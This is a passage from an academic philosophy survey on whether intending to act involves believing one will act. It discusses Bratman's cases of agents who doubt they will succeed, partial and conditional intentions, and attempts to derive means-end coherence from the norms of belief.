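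But Davidson's point about saying doesn't depend on his verdicts. Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, gives a more natural account of how a speaker conveys an intention. Suppose that on a free Sunday your roommate tells you that you are out of eggs, and you say "I will go to the store today". Your words directly express a belief. Your roommate may wonder why you believe this, notice that you'd want eggs and that going is up to you, and conclude that you intend to go. You have expressed the intention indirectly, much as a guest who says "It's cold in here" can ask someone to close the window. Lennertz supports this with the case of a predictable sleepwalker, who can use the same sentence to say where his afternoon nap will take him without expressing an intention. A speaker can also cancel the suggestion that she intends to go, though not the belief, without taking her words back,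 by adding that Sandy will drag her to the store however hard she resists.

This answers the worry that intentions would be inexpressible, but it is a weak argument against Marušić and Schwenkler, because they could accept nearly all of it. Your roommate works out what your belief is based on and infers that you intend to go. On Marušić and Schwenkler's theory, this is exactly how one tells whether a belief is an intention.

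Levy also appeals to what speakers merely suggest, but he thinks they express the intention and suggest the belief. If so, a speaker should be able to cancel the belief. Yet "I am going to scale this mountain but I don't believe I'll make it" sounds wrong. Levy thinks other factors interfere, for instance that people hear "I don't believe I'll make it" as "I believe I won't". He prefers to test "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it", which does sound fine. But the argument from expression was about "I'm going to", and for that sentence Lennertz seems to be right that the speaker can't cancel the belief.

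H. P. Grice claimed in 1971 that there is something odd about "I intend to go, but I might not". In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend says that he'll enjoy it. The man then adds that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that he should have said from the start that he intends to go *if he isn't in prison*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention says this oddity would be easy to explain if intention were a kind of belief, but grants that there may be other explanations.

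But such sentences often aren't odd. Marušić and Schwenkler themselves imagine Annie saying that she intends to go to a party but isn't sure she will, because she may end up watching Netflix, and they treat this as a normal remark by someone who only partially intends to go. The concert-goer's friend may be annoyed only because he hears about the police after he has started to count on the concert.

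Levy proposes a better test, which leaves speech out altogether. It relies on Moore's paradox, the observation that "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining" is absurd even though it could be true. The sentence is as absurd to think as to say. "I'm going to take the 9:10, but I don't believe I will" is also absurd to say. If intending to do something entails believing that you will do it, it should be equally absurd for Ana to decide silently to take the train while not believing that she will. Levy thinks it is unclear whether this is absurd, and he cites Anscombe's man who is as certain as he can be that he'll break down under torture and is still determined not to. This seems to be the right question, but we can't answer it from how sentences sound. The answer depends on whether the man really intends to hold out, which is what the two sides disagree about.

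### "I'll probably go"

Lennertz's main argument is about a sentence that other writers had mostly overlooked. Suppose you're out of eggs but have a busy day, so you tell your roommate, "I will probably go to the store today". You imply that you don't outright believe you'll go, since otherwise you'd have left out "probably". (In the same way, someone who says that most people came to the party implies that not everyone did.) Yet you also seem to convey more than a forecast. If you then lend your car to a neighbour for the day, knowing that you need it to get to the store, your roommate can fairly object, which would make no sense if you had only been estimating the odds.

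You might have meant that you expect to form an intention later, but then lending the car now wouldn't conflict with anything you had expressed. Or you might have expressed a conditional intention, such as to go if the store stays open late. Lennertz objects that your roommate understands you without knowing what your going depends on. He thinks two possibilities remain. You may have an ordinary intention to go without believing that you will, in which case intending doesn't imply believing. Or you may have a partial intention, which doesn't commit you to going, in which case intending doesn't imply commitment. He leaves open which is right.

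Marušić and Schwenkler would choose the partial intention, because they already match weak intentions with weak beliefs. But the match is incomplete, because someone who says "It is improbable that I will go to the store" expresses low confidence and, as Lennertz notes, doesn't seem to express even a faint intention. Marušić and Schwenkler could answer that this confidence rests on evidence and not on reasons for going. That may be true, but it makes their explanation less simple, and simplicity was its main advantage.

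The example also weakens an argument by David Velleman. He asks why people can't say "I will go, but I don't believe that I will" if they can intend to do what they don't believe they'll do. Lennertz replies that "I will" is the natural way to state an intention only for someone who also has the belief. Someone without it can naturally say "I will probably go, but I might not" instead.

### Planning, and knowing what one is doing

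Velleman similarly asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he is agnostic about whether he'll be there. Levy answers, much as Davidson would, that other people rely on what Velleman tells them and need not rely on his intention. This doesn't cover Velleman's own plans, since he doesn't have to tell himself anything. For those, Levy suggests, Velleman need only believe that he might be in Chicago or has a reasonable chance of being there.

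That is enough for tentative plans, but people also make firm ones. Marušić and Schwenkler note that if Petra is worried about an airline strike, she won't book a hotel room that she can't cancel. They conclude that her intention is only to fly if there is no strike. One could equally say that she is as set on Paris as ever and only her confidence has dropped. On that reading, firm planning requires a belief that usually, but not always, accompanies an intention. Beliefs that nobody would call intentions also support plans. Ana, for example, packs a sandwich because she expects to be hungry on the train. So what people plan on is better evidence of what they believe than of what an intention is.

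Transparency also has apparent exceptions. In *Davidson on pure intending*, Speaks (2009) says that he intends to get up early because he has a seminar to prepare, but believes that he will because he trusts his alarm clock. Either reason would be a natural answer to "Will you be up early?", depending on what the other person seemed to doubt. Marušić and Schwenkler claim only that transparency holds in ordinary cases where the matter is up to the agent. Sarah Paul, who thinks that people first decide and then infer what they will do, can say that in those cases the inference is too obvious to mention. If the inference were quick and habitual, people would give the same answers whether or not they had made it.

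The last argument Levy examines is that if acting intentionally involves believing that one is doing the thing, this helps explain how people know what they are doing without watching themselves. Levy objects that the explanation is too broad, because it would also give people the same kind of knowledge of what they *will* do. "I'm making bread" can be true of someone who is reading the newspaper while the dough rises, and "I'm flying to Nepal" can be true of a pilot who will crash on the way. But "I will fly to Nepal" is false if the pilot never gets there, even if the only reason is a change of mind.

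Levy is right about the difference, but a belief theory requires only that people believe they will do what they intend, not that they always know it. Beliefs of any kind amount to knowledge only when the person isn't at much risk of being wrong. Levy calls it ad hoc to limit knowledge of one's future acts to cases where that risk is low, though he accepts the same limit for knowledge in general. He concludes, more cautiously than some of his arguments suggest, that we should withhold judgment on whether intending involves believing until someone finds better grounds for it.

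People believe *that* something is so, but they usually intend *to* do something, which suggests that an intention isn't the sort of thing that could be true or false. This seems to count against Marušić and Schwenkler, who reply that one should be careful about drawing conclusions about the mind from the surface grammar of English. They are right, and the same caution applies to "I'm going to." People have told Lennertz that "I will probably go" and "I may go" become the same sentence in Mandarin, so distinctions that look firm in English may not carry over. When someone says without qualification that she is going to do something, her words are good evidence that she believes it. But we can't tell from them whether the belief is her intention or just accompanies it, because she would say the same things if the two were distinct but regularly occurred together.

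## Cases of intending without believing one will succeed

If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, nobody can intend an act while doubting that she will succeed. Critics of cognitivism have described several people who seem to do this. They use these examples against different claims, and a reply that works for one example often fails for another.

### The doubtful agents

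Donald Davidson argued in 1971 against the claim that people who do something intentionally believe that they are doing it. In his example, a man writing on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them wants to make ten legible copies. He presses hard but doubts that he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom sheet. All ten copies turn out legible. Davidson held that the man made them intentionally, though while he was writing, "all he knows is that he is trying". Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, adapts the example to intentions for the future. If the man can write with the intention of making ten copies without believing that he is succeeding, he can also intend this morning to make them in the afternoon without believing that he will.

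Suppose the copier has often tried to make ten copies with the same pen and paper, and all ten were legible in 30 per cent of his attempts. He is therefore 30 per cent confident that all ten will be legible today. His doubt is reasonable, so a cognitivist can't dismiss it as nervousness.

In Michael Bratman's example, he intends to stop at the bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he is likely to go onto autopilot and forget to stop. Stopping is easy, and he has no plans to change his mind, yet he doubts that he'll do it. This counts against the claim that people believe they will do what they intend. So does Alfred Mele's example of a free-throw shooter who intends to sink the shot but thinks there is a good chance he'll miss, because his control over his arms is imperfect.

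Bratman also imagines someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows this. Since each target is hard to hit, it makes sense to try for both. Suppose he hits the left one. He surely hit it intentionally. If people intend whatever they do intentionally, he intended to hit it, and because he treated the targets alike, he intended to hit the right one too. But it would be irrational to intend two things that he knows he can't both do, and he doesn't seem irrational. Bratman makes the same point with someone who applies to two law schools, knowing that she can't get into both. He concludes that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. The problem is worse for anyone who holds both that people intend whatever they do intentionally and that intending to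 do something involves believing one will do it. On that view, the player believes of each target that he'll hit it, while knowing that he won't hit both.

Bratman has an answer to the objection that these people only hope to succeed. It is clearest in another of his cases, in which a person sets out on a difficult rescue without believing either that she'll succeed or that she'll fail. Because she is determined to succeed, she has to work out how to reach the victim, and she can't agree to be somewhere else that afternoon. Someone who merely hoped for a rescue could do nothing and make other plans. The copier, too, has to find a hard pen and enough carbon paper, and he can't promise the last of the paper to a colleague. Any reply to the cases has to explain why people who doubt they'll succeed must still take the means to their ends and avoid conflicting plans.

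### Intending only to try

Gilbert Harman and David Velleman reply that in such cases people intend only to try. The copier is sure he'll try to make ten copies, so his belief matches his intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, David Pears and Hugh McCann both object that someone who tries and fails doesn't seem to have done what he intended. If the tenth sheet is blank, the copier has tried as hard as he meant to, but he'll think he fell short of what he intended, and he may well reach for fresh paper. The reply also doesn't fit the cyclist, because he doubts whether he'll remember to try.

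Someone who intends only to try to make ten copies must still take means, since trying largely consists in doing what one thinks will produce them. But if two pens would both do for an honest attempt, the copier takes the one more likely to mark the bottom sheet. So he must be in some state that aims at the copies themselves rather than at having tried. McCann calls anything a person fixes on in this way a settled objective, and he argued in 1991 that the rational constraints on intention apply to all settled objectives. If he is right, the reply does little to help the cognitivist, because the copier still has a settled objective that he doesn't believe he'll achieve.

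Bratman says that the video-game player intends only to try to hit each target. The player shoots "with the intention" of hitting the left target, but Bratman considers this phrase ambiguous and thinks that here it reports only a desire that guides the player's conduct. McCann objects that this account multiplies states that resemble intentions. One could instead say that the player intends to hit each target, and that the demand for consistent intentions can be ignored when there is a good enough reason.

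Bratman's account of the player also weakens his argument about the doubtful agents. The player has to aim and fire to hit the left target, but according to Bratman he doesn't intend to hit it. So having to take the means to something doesn't prove that one intends it, and Bratman has to rely instead on the demand to avoid conflicting plans. That demand looks much weaker when the odds are long. If the law-school applicant has a 30 per cent chance at each school and can't get into both, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting into one if she applies to both, but only 30 per cent if she avoids the conflict by applying to one. If the copier had a second method that couldn't succeed along with the first, it would be just as sensible for him to pursue both. So perhaps he looks like someone who intends to make ten copies only because he has no way to hedge.

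The cyclist is therefore a better example for Bratman than the copier. The cyclist has decided to stop at the bookstore, and if he now arranged to meet someone across town at closing time, he would be going back on that decision, even if he was likely to forget it.

### Partial and conditional intentions

Richard Holton thinks that philosophers have posed the question badly by asking only about all-out belief. His 2008 paper "Partial Belief, Partial Intention", as summarised in his *Bibliography*, develops an account of partial belief that he considers more realistic than the usual one, which uses precise degrees of confidence. It then introduces partial intentions, which stand to all-out intentions much as partial beliefs stand to all-out beliefs. The idea applies to people who keep two plans going for a single end. Someone with overdue library books might pack the books, in case he can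 return them, and his laptop, in case he has to renew them online. He hasn't settled on either plan, but it would be irrational to leave the laptop at home while he keeps both. So partial intentions still require a person to take means to his ends, but they let him pursue competing plans.

This describes the video-game player well, though it may not be needed even there, since an ordinary intention to hit one target or the other would also explain why he shoots at both. But the copier has only one plan and pursues it wholeheartedly. His small chance of success doesn't imply that his commitment is weak.

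Marušić and Schwenkler also say that doubtful agents have partial intentions, but they separate weak intentions from incomplete ones. An intention is weak when the person hasn't fully made up her mind, like Annie's intention to go to the party. It is incomplete when it covers only some circumstances, and then it can be perfectly firm. They borrow a formula from Luca Ferrero, in which φ stands for the act:

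x intends to [PRE P1, P2 … Pm] (φ IF C1, C2 … Cn)

The Cs are conditions without which the agent would choose not to act. Annie intends to go to the party if she doesn't have the flu, because with the flu she would rather stay at home. The Ps are preconditions without which she couldn't act even if she wanted to, such as the party taking place.

Marušić and Schwenkler treat the shooter's and the cyclist's doubts as doubts about preconditions. The shooter intends to sink the shot on the precondition that he doesn't shoot it wrongly, and the cyclist intends to stop on the precondition that his attention doesn't lapse. By the same reasoning, the copier intends to make ten copies on the precondition that he doesn't press too lightly. He is only 30 per cent confident that he'll make them, but he can be nearly certain that he'll make them *if he presses hard enough*. His intention and belief match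 again, and neither is weak.

This seems right where the condition is out of the agent's hands. Lennertz describes a shopper who can't reach the store before 8:15 and isn't sure that it stays open until nine. She can't change the opening hours, and it is natural to say that she intends to go if the store is still open. The proposal works less well for the man making copies. "Hard enough" just means hard enough to make ten copies, so he believes little more than that he'll make them if he does what it takes. Someone who has no intention of making any copies could believe the same about himself.

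The conditional analysis also fails to explain why the copier must press hard. Pressing hard is his means of making the copies, so if his hand slackens he is neglecting his own project. But believing that he'll make them *if* he presses hard enough doesn't require him to press hard, any more than believing that he'll be rich if he wins the lottery requires him to buy a ticket. Similarly, if the cyclist can tie a ribbon to his handlebars as a reminder, his intention gives him a reason to do so. Marušić and Schwenkler come close to this problem when they raise the questions of whether a person who expects to lapse could guard against it, and what to make of her intention if she doesn't. They leave these questions open, but the answers matter because the cyclist seems to intend to stop at the bookstore, and remembering is part of what he has to make sure of.

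### Believing something about the means

Kieran Setiya's 2007 theory requires only that a person who acts intentionally believe she is doing *one* of the things she is doing intentionally. The copier meets this condition because he believes he is writing and pressing on the paper, and he is doing both in order to make ten copies. The shooter meets it because he believes he is throwing the ball. Neither has to believe that he is succeeding in anything further, so their doubts are consistent with the theory.

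In 2008, however, Setiya described a case that even this claim doesn't cover. A man is recovering from paralysis, and movement is slowly returning to his hand. With the hand anaesthetised and behind his back, he tries to clench his fist without knowing whether he can, and he succeeds. He seems to have clenched his fist intentionally, but unlike the copier, who presses on the paper to make copies, he wasn't doing anything else as a means to clenching it. If his belief that he was trying were enough to meet the condition, the condition would be hardly stronger than the claim that people who act intentionally know what they are trying to do.

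The weaker condition also concerns people who are already acting, whereas the cyclist forms his intention at his desk, before he has done anything about it. A theory of his intention therefore needs a further condition. The copier's belief that he is writing also doesn't help a cognitivist explain, by appeal to the copier's beliefs, why he has to take means to his end. That belief is about the means he is already taking, and he could have it without caring how many copies he makes.

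Michael Thompson challenges Davidson's description of the copier instead. Just as a pilot who is going to crash can truly say that he is flying to Nepal, the copier may know that he is making ten copies even if he isn't sure that they're going through the first time. This is persuasive if the copier means to check the sheets and start again when they fail. With a 30 per cent chance each time, his chance of producing a good set within five attempts is about 83 per cent (one minus 0.7 to the fifth power), so he might well believe that he'll have one by the end of the day. Davidson's example therefore works best when the copier has only one attempt. Even then, Thompson could say that the copier is making ten copies for as long as he is writing, but the copier is still only 30 per cent confident that there *will* be ten.

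### Partial belief

Pears and Setiya both allow that a person can intend to do something without fully believing that she will do it. Pears wrote in 1985 that she must at least believe that her intention gives her some chance of doing it. Setiya later required that in forming the intention, she become more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise be. The copier meets both conditions. He would be very unlikely to make ten copies by accident, but because he intends to make them, he gives himself a 30 per cent chance.

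Alonso asks how much confidence is enough. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the copier doesn't intend to make ten copies, and many other people who are undecided about whether they'll succeed also lack an intention, so the change hardly helps. Another option is to define suspending judgment as having a confidence of between about 33 and 66 per cent, and to require more than 33 per cent for intending. The copier then falls three points short, although a slightly better record would put him over the threshold without changing what he is doing. Pears holds that any confidence above zero is enough, which fits someone who intends to climb Everest.

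But if the copier is 30 per cent confident of success, he should be 70 per cent confident of failure. Alonso points out that 70 per cent may be enough for belief. In that case the copier could rationally intend to make ten copies while believing that he won't, which is the opposite of what cognitivists set out to show. Bratman should be uncomfortable with this result too, because he thinks people's intentions should be consistent with their beliefs. The best response is probably to deny that 70 per cent is enough. Someone who draws a card from a shuffled pack is 75 per cent confident that it isn't a heart, but it would be odd for her to say she believes it isn't.

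Alonso's main criticism concerns planning. Cognitivism was attractive partly because it explained how people can build further plans on what they intend. *Planning on a Prior Intention* (Alonso 2020) distinguishes building further plans on an intention from working out how to carry it out. Someone who intends to spend the weekend in Chicago can plan to see a Bulls game there. In making this plan he assumes that he'll get to Chicago, since he can't go to the game otherwise. But he can choose a flight without assuming that he'll arrive. This distinction explains a good deal about the copier. He can doubt that he'll make ten copies and still have to choose a pen, because choosing one doesn't require him to assume that he'll succeed. He would be assuming it if he planned to hand out the copies at a five o'clock meeting.

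Mele thinks that people can coordinate their plans without believing that they'll succeed. In his example, the basketball player Dumars is about to take a foul shot with three seconds left and his team four points behind. The team has a plan for this situation but doesn't expect it to get much further than his first shot. On his way to the foul line, Dumars forms an intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game. Alonso replies that Dumars can give the interview whether or not the strategy works, so he isn't planning on its success. John Brunero suggests that people can plan in light of the probability of success, as when a player takes up a position for the rebound in case a teammate misses. But the rebounder doesn't need the shot to go in either, and Brunero doesn't say how planning in light of a probability differs from planning on a belief about what the probability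 is.

Whether the copier's partial belief, at 30 per cent, is enough for him to count on having the copies at five depends on what is at stake. Suppose that counting on them is worth 100 to him if they come out and nothing if they don't, while booking the office photocopier is worth 40 either way. The expected value of counting on them is then 0.3 × 100, or 30, so he should book the photocopier. If his confidence stayed the same but successful carbon copies were worth 200 to him, the expected value would be 60, and he should count on them.

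Alonso concludes from reasoning of this kind that a partial belief, unlike a full one, can't support further plans by itself. He also concludes that when someone does plan on success at low odds, his plans rest on something like a settled assumption that he'll succeed, which is neither a partial nor a full belief. Alonso calls this reliance, and thinks it can be based on practical considerations as well as on evidence. He also doubts that people always have all the valuations the calculation needs.

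This is a good objection to anyone who expects partial belief to explain everything that full belief was supposed to explain. It seems less damaging to Pears's claim about intention. The copier usually shouldn't plan to hand out copies without a fallback, so a theory of his intention doesn't have to license such a plan. But the objection does leave Pears with less reason to treat the partial belief as part of the intention. Davidson agreed with him that nobody intends to do what she thinks she has no chance of doing, but held that some confidence of success is necessary for intending without being part of the intention. The cases don't settle this disagreement, because the copier is 30 per cent confident of success on either view.

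### Using the word loosely

A cognitivist can also say that the copier doesn't strictly intend to make ten copies, and that people merely talk as if he did. Grice's remarks about the concert-goer suggest this, and so does the use of "I intend" as a hedge. Bratman can't object on principle to the claim that people use the word loosely, since he finds an ambiguity in "with the intention of" in his discussion of the video games.

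But we seem to expect as much of doubtful agents as of confident ones, which would be surprising if the doubtful agents intended only in a loose sense. It would be strange to tell the cyclist that he needn't bring his wallet because he will probably forget to stop anyway. If he isn't going to bring it, he should give up the plan. A cognitivist could reserve the word "intention" for people who are confident of success, but would then need another account of the state that makes the cyclist take his wallet and keep the hour before closing time free. That account would probably apply to confident people too, leaving it unclear what their belief in success adds to their being settled on the act.

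### What the cases leave standing

Grice thought that a person who intends to do something is sure that she'll do it. The cyclist and the shooter are good counterexamples to this and to the weaker claim that everyone who intends an act believes outright that she will perform it. The cognitivist's best reply is the conditional analysis, which works only if remembering to stop or pressing hard is a condition of the agent's plan and not part of it. The counterexamples matter most to philosophers who want to derive means-end coherence from norms for belief, because the cyclist has to take the means without the belief that the derivation needs.

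The video games prove less, because Bratman's argument depends on the claim that it is irrational to have intentions one knows one can't carry out together. Lennertz mentions puzzles, known as the calendar paradox and the preface paradox for intention, which suggest that this isn't always irrational. Suppose someone has fifty appointments this month and is 97 per cent confident of keeping each one. If the risks are independent, her chance of keeping all fifty is about 22 per cent. She may intend to keep each of them while expecting to miss at least one, and nobody would advise her to cancel an appointment at random to make her intentions consistent with her expectations. Cognitivists can take some comfort from this example, since the same is true of beliefs. An author can believe every sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake.

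Holton concludes that the main connections between intention and belief are normative rather than essential: a rational person's intentions and expectations should fit together in certain ways, but she can intend to do something without believing that she will. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he requires at most a partial belief that one will do the thing *if one tries*. This gives the right result for the cyclist, who may be almost certain that he'd manage to stop if he tried. The copier is certain to try, so his confidence that he'll succeed if he tries is still only 30 per cent. Holton's conclusion is compatible with people usually believing they'll do what they intend, and with their needing that belief, or at least Alonso's reliance, before they build further plans on the intention. Ana seldom oversleeps, so she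 believes that she'll be on the 9:10, and the people in Leeds can arrange their morning around her. If she had only a 30 per cent chance of catching the train, she could still intend to catch it and would still have to set her alarm, but she ought to tell them to start without her.

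## Whether the norms of intention follow from the norms of belief

The cyclist who may forget to stop at the bookstore still has to bring his wallet. Cognitivists about practical reason think this is because people who neglect the means to their ends have a fault in their beliefs. On this view, if Ana intends to be in Leeds by noon but never forms the intention to take the train she needs to get there, she is confused about what will happen.

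### Two requirements that look alike

Let E be an end and M a means to it, and let P and Q be any two propositions. Stated more exactly, the two requirements are then:

- **Means-end coherence.** Rationality requires that, if you intend to do E and believe you'll do E only if you intend to do M, you intend to do M.
- **Belief closure.** Rationality requires that, if you believe P and believe that Q is true if P is, you believe Q.

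Both are requirements on combinations of attitudes. Ana can satisfy means-end coherence by intending to take the 9:10, by giving up on Leeds, or by ceasing to believe that she needs that train. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) explains why it would be a mistake to demand the first. Suppose a man decides at midnight, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum. He is irrational if he keeps this intention and doesn't find out which shops are open, but it doesn't follow that he ought to find out. He would do better to forget the rum. Similarly, someone who believes P on poor grounds should reconsider P rather than go on to believe Q because of it.

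Means-end coherence requires a person to intend only what she thinks she has to *intend* to achieve her end, not everything she thinks has to happen. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, imagines a teacher who intends to grade fairly and believes that he can't do it without hurting some students' feelings. He doesn't have to intend to hurt them. But if he believes that he'll grade fairly only if he intends to hide the names on the papers, he must intend to hide them, or give up either that belief or his intention to grade fairly.

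### The derivation

Gilbert Harman proposed in 1976 that the two kinds of reasoning share a principle. As Levy explains in *Why Cognitivism?*, Harman takes theoretical reasoning to be an attempt to make one's beliefs explain one another better. He also thinks that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Forming an intention therefore changes one's beliefs, and one has to judge the change partly by how well it fits with one's other beliefs.

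In Ana's case, the argument goes like this:

1. Ana intends to be in Leeds by noon. If intending involves believing, she believes that she'll be there by noon.
2. She believes that she'll be there by noon only if she takes the 9:10.
3. By belief closure, she must believe that she'll take the 9:10, or else give up one of the beliefs in steps 1 and 2.
4. She believes that she'll take the 9:10 only if she intends to take it, since she isn't going to board it by accident.
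5. By belief closure again, she must believe that she intends to take the 9:10, or else give up one of her earlier beliefs.

If Ana gives up one of these beliefs, she also stops being means-end incoherent. If she no longer believes that she'll be in Leeds, she no longer intends to be there, because intending to do something involves believing that you'll do it. If she stops believing that she needs the 9:10, or that she won't catch it without intending to, she can coherently intend to be in Leeds without intending to take that train.

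A similar argument explains why intentions should be consistent. In Brunero's example, someone intends to travel to New York this afternoon and also to San Francisco, while believing that if he goes to one he won't go to the other. If he believes that he'll do whatever he intends, he has three beliefs that can't all be true.

However, the derivation for Ana stops one step too early. In step 5 she believes that she intends to take the train, but means-end coherence requires her to intend to take it.

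### Believing that one intends

Bratman has pointed out since the early 1980s that a person can have this belief without the intention. In one of his examples, a man wrongly believes that he intends to shop on Tuesday. Suppose he has invited friends to dinner that evening and knows that he can feed them only if he intends to shop. He believes that he'll feed them, that he'll shop, and that he intends to shop, so his beliefs satisfy closure. But he has never settled on going. Perhaps he has thought about the trip so often that it feels as if he has already decided. He is means-end incoherent, but this doesn't follow from the derivation.

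Harman can reply that, on his account, an intention represents itself as what will get the act done. If Ana reasons properly, she concludes something like "I'll take the 9:10 as a result of this very conclusion", rather than observing that she has a certain intention. On Harman's view, reaching that conclusion by practical reasoning *is* forming the intention. This reply works for people who complete their reasoning, but Bratman's shopper didn't, and belief closure doesn't require that a belief come from any particular piece of reasoning. Harman still has to explain what is wrong with having the belief without the intention.

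Kieran Setiya's version of the derivation deals with this more carefully. He has two formulas, both of which Levy sets out. They are easier to follow if C stands for "I will do M because I now intend to do M":

- **Cognitive formula.** Rationality requires that, if you intend to do E and believe that you won't do E unless C is true, you believe C.
- **Practical formula.** Rationality requires that, if you intend to do E and believe that you won't do E unless C is true, you now intend to do M.

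The word "now" is there because people can often put off forming an intention. In an example of Brunero's, someone intends to buy a house next year and knows that this will take paperwork. He needn't already intend to do the paperwork if he trusts himself to form that intention when the time comes. The word "because" excludes cases in which the means will come about whatever the person intends. Ana can be sure of reaching Leeds without having decided to take the 9:10 if she thinks that a friend will drag her onto it anyway.

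The cognitive formula is just belief closure if we assume that intending to do E involves believing that one will. To get from there to the practical formula, Setiya has to rule out people who believe C without intending to do M. C is false of such people, because it is true only if they now intend to do M. Setiya argues that their false belief is itself irrational in these circumstances, by the ordinary standards for belief. On his own theory of intention, believing C comes very close to intending to do M. The shopper lacks only the "desire-like" element, which Setiya leaves unexplained.

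Wallace gives a fuller reason why the false belief would be irrational. He thinks that people have ready access to their intentions, so a moment's reflection would show the shopper that he hasn't settled on going. Wallace also doubts that the mistake could last. If the shopper kept sincerely believing that he intended to go on Tuesday, he would keep the morning free and refuse other invitations, and then it would be hard to say what he lacked that an intention requires. Finally, Wallace doubts that means-end coherence applies to intentions buried too deeply for reflection to reach. Someone with an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight doesn't seem irrational for failing to plan the revenge.

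This makes Bratman's shopper look like an unusual case, but it doesn't explain why he should form the intention. Wallace says that if a person can rationally believe that she intends something only when she does intend it, then the demand for coherent beliefs can lead her to form the intention. But norms for belief don't usually work that way. If I believe that I've locked my front door and discover that I haven't, they require me to give up the belief, not to lock the door so that it becomes true. I may have good reason to lock the door, such as keeping burglars out, but that reason doesn't come from the norms for belief.

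Brunero and Bratman both think the gap is still open. Brunero notes that a person can be wrong about his own mind without any conflict among his attitudes. He suggests that the cognitivist's best reply may be to excuse the shopper. We already excuse people who don't know what their ends require, so perhaps we can also excuse someone who doesn't know that he lacks the intention his end requires. This seems reasonable, since most of us would probably call the shopper muddled, and irrational only if he noticed that he didn't intend to shop and still did nothing about it. If so, the missing step is a problem for cognitivists but doesn't refute their view.

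### Starting from a weaker belief

The derivation's first step is more vulnerable, because the cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. Harman replies that such people intend only to *try*. This protects the assumption that intending involves believing, but Brunero argues that it ruins the derivation. In his example, a man wants to lift a heavy log off his porch, doubts that he can, and knows that he'll succeed only if he bends his knees. If he doesn't intend to bend them, he is means-end incoherent. But he can *try* to lift the log with straight legs, as he did last time, when he failed. So if he intends only to try, he breaks no rule by keeping his legs straight.

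David Velleman says instead that the word "intention" is ambiguous. It can mean a plan, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, or a goal, which she pursues without regarding its outcome as settled. Only a plan involves believing that she will succeed. Brunero replies that the man has to bend his knees whether he has a plan or a goal. A derivation that covers only plans therefore leaves part of means-end coherence unexplained.

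John Broome suggested a different connection between intention and belief. On his proposal, what goes with believing that you'll do something is *believing* that you intend to do it, and the intention alone isn't enough. This makes room for people who have intentions they are unaware of and no expectation of carrying them out. For anyone who knows her own mind, as Ana does, the derivation can go ahead as before. But the cyclist knows perfectly well that he intends to stop, and he still doubts that he'll do it. Broome's link may describe most people most of the time, but a requirement that applies to the cyclist can't depend on it. (Levy lists Broome among the critics of the cognitivist explanation.)

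Wallace tries to do without the belief in success altogether. He thinks that a person who intends to do something must at least believe that it is possible for her to do it. If Ana intends to be in Leeds and hasn't formed the intention to take the train, then, provided she is minimally aware of her own state of mind, she has three beliefs:

- It is possible for me to be in Leeds by noon.
- It is possible for me to be in Leeds by noon only if I intend to take the 9:10.
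- I don't intend to take the 9:10.

These can't all be true, so the fault in Ana's intentions shows up as an inconsistency in her beliefs, even if she has no idea whether she'll make it to Leeds.

Brunero thinks the second belief misstates what Ana knows about the train. Write L for "I'm in Leeds by noon", T for "I intend to take the 9:10", and ◇ for "it is possible that". Wallace reads the second belief as ◇L → T, which is inconsistent with ◇L and ¬T. But Ana has learned from the timetable that she can't be in Leeds by noon without intending to take the train, or ¬◇(L ∧ ¬T), which is consistent with ◇L and ¬T. To adapt one of Brunero's examples, a man spending the day in London can believe that he isn't going to Leeds or to Yorkshire, that he could go to either, and that he couldn't go to Leeds without going to Yorkshire. On Wallace's reading, Ana could infer from not intending to take the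 train that it is impossible for her to be in Leeds by noon, when she should infer only that she won't be.

Wallace has a possible defence, because he takes possibility here to depend on the agent's own assumptions. He rules out getting to his office by helicopter because he has no reason to think that one will turn up, though he doesn't regard it as physically impossible. So perhaps Ana's beliefs rule out her getting to Leeds, given that she doesn't intend to catch the train. But Brunero points out that this defence has a problem with people who notice their own incoherence. Once Ana sees that her beliefs rule out her being in Leeds, she no longer believes that it is possible in this sense. On Wallace's theory, she then no longer intends to go, so there is nothing to criticise. The first belief, that the end is possible, is also a problem for the theory, because a man can intend to go shopping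 this evening when he isn't sure that the only mall in town is open, and so isn't sure that he can.

Brunero therefore builds what he considers the best version available to a cognitivist. It assumes only that nobody intends to do what she believes she *certainly won't* do. If Ana is means-end incoherent and knows it, she believes that she doesn't intend to take the 9:10, and that if she doesn't intend to take it, she certainly won't be in Leeds by noon. By belief closure, she must either conclude that she certainly won't be there by noon or give up one of those two beliefs. If she draws the conclusion, she no longer intends to be there by noon. If she stops believing that the train is necessary, she is no longer means-end incoherent. And if she stops believing that she doesn't intend to take it, it will normally be because she has decided to take it.

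This version applies to all the doubtful agents, including the copier with his 30 per cent chance. Brunero argues that Anscombe's prisoner, who is determined not to break down under torture but certain that he will, need not be an exception, because he may intend to hold out for as long as he can, and he isn't certain that he'll fail to do that. The case would be a counterexample if he intended to hold out for a specific period and was certain that he wouldn't last that long, but it is much less obvious that he has that intention. Brunero also doubts that an intention could play its usual role in planning if the agent were certain of not fulfilling it. If Ana were certain that she wouldn't be in Leeds, no step would look to her like a way of getting there, so she would have nothing to plan.

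### Which belief to give up

Even if this version works, so that everyone who is means-end incoherent also violates belief closure, cognitivists would still have to show that the requirement on belief *explains* the requirement on intention. Brunero argues that it doesn't, mainly by considering how a person should get out of the incoherence.

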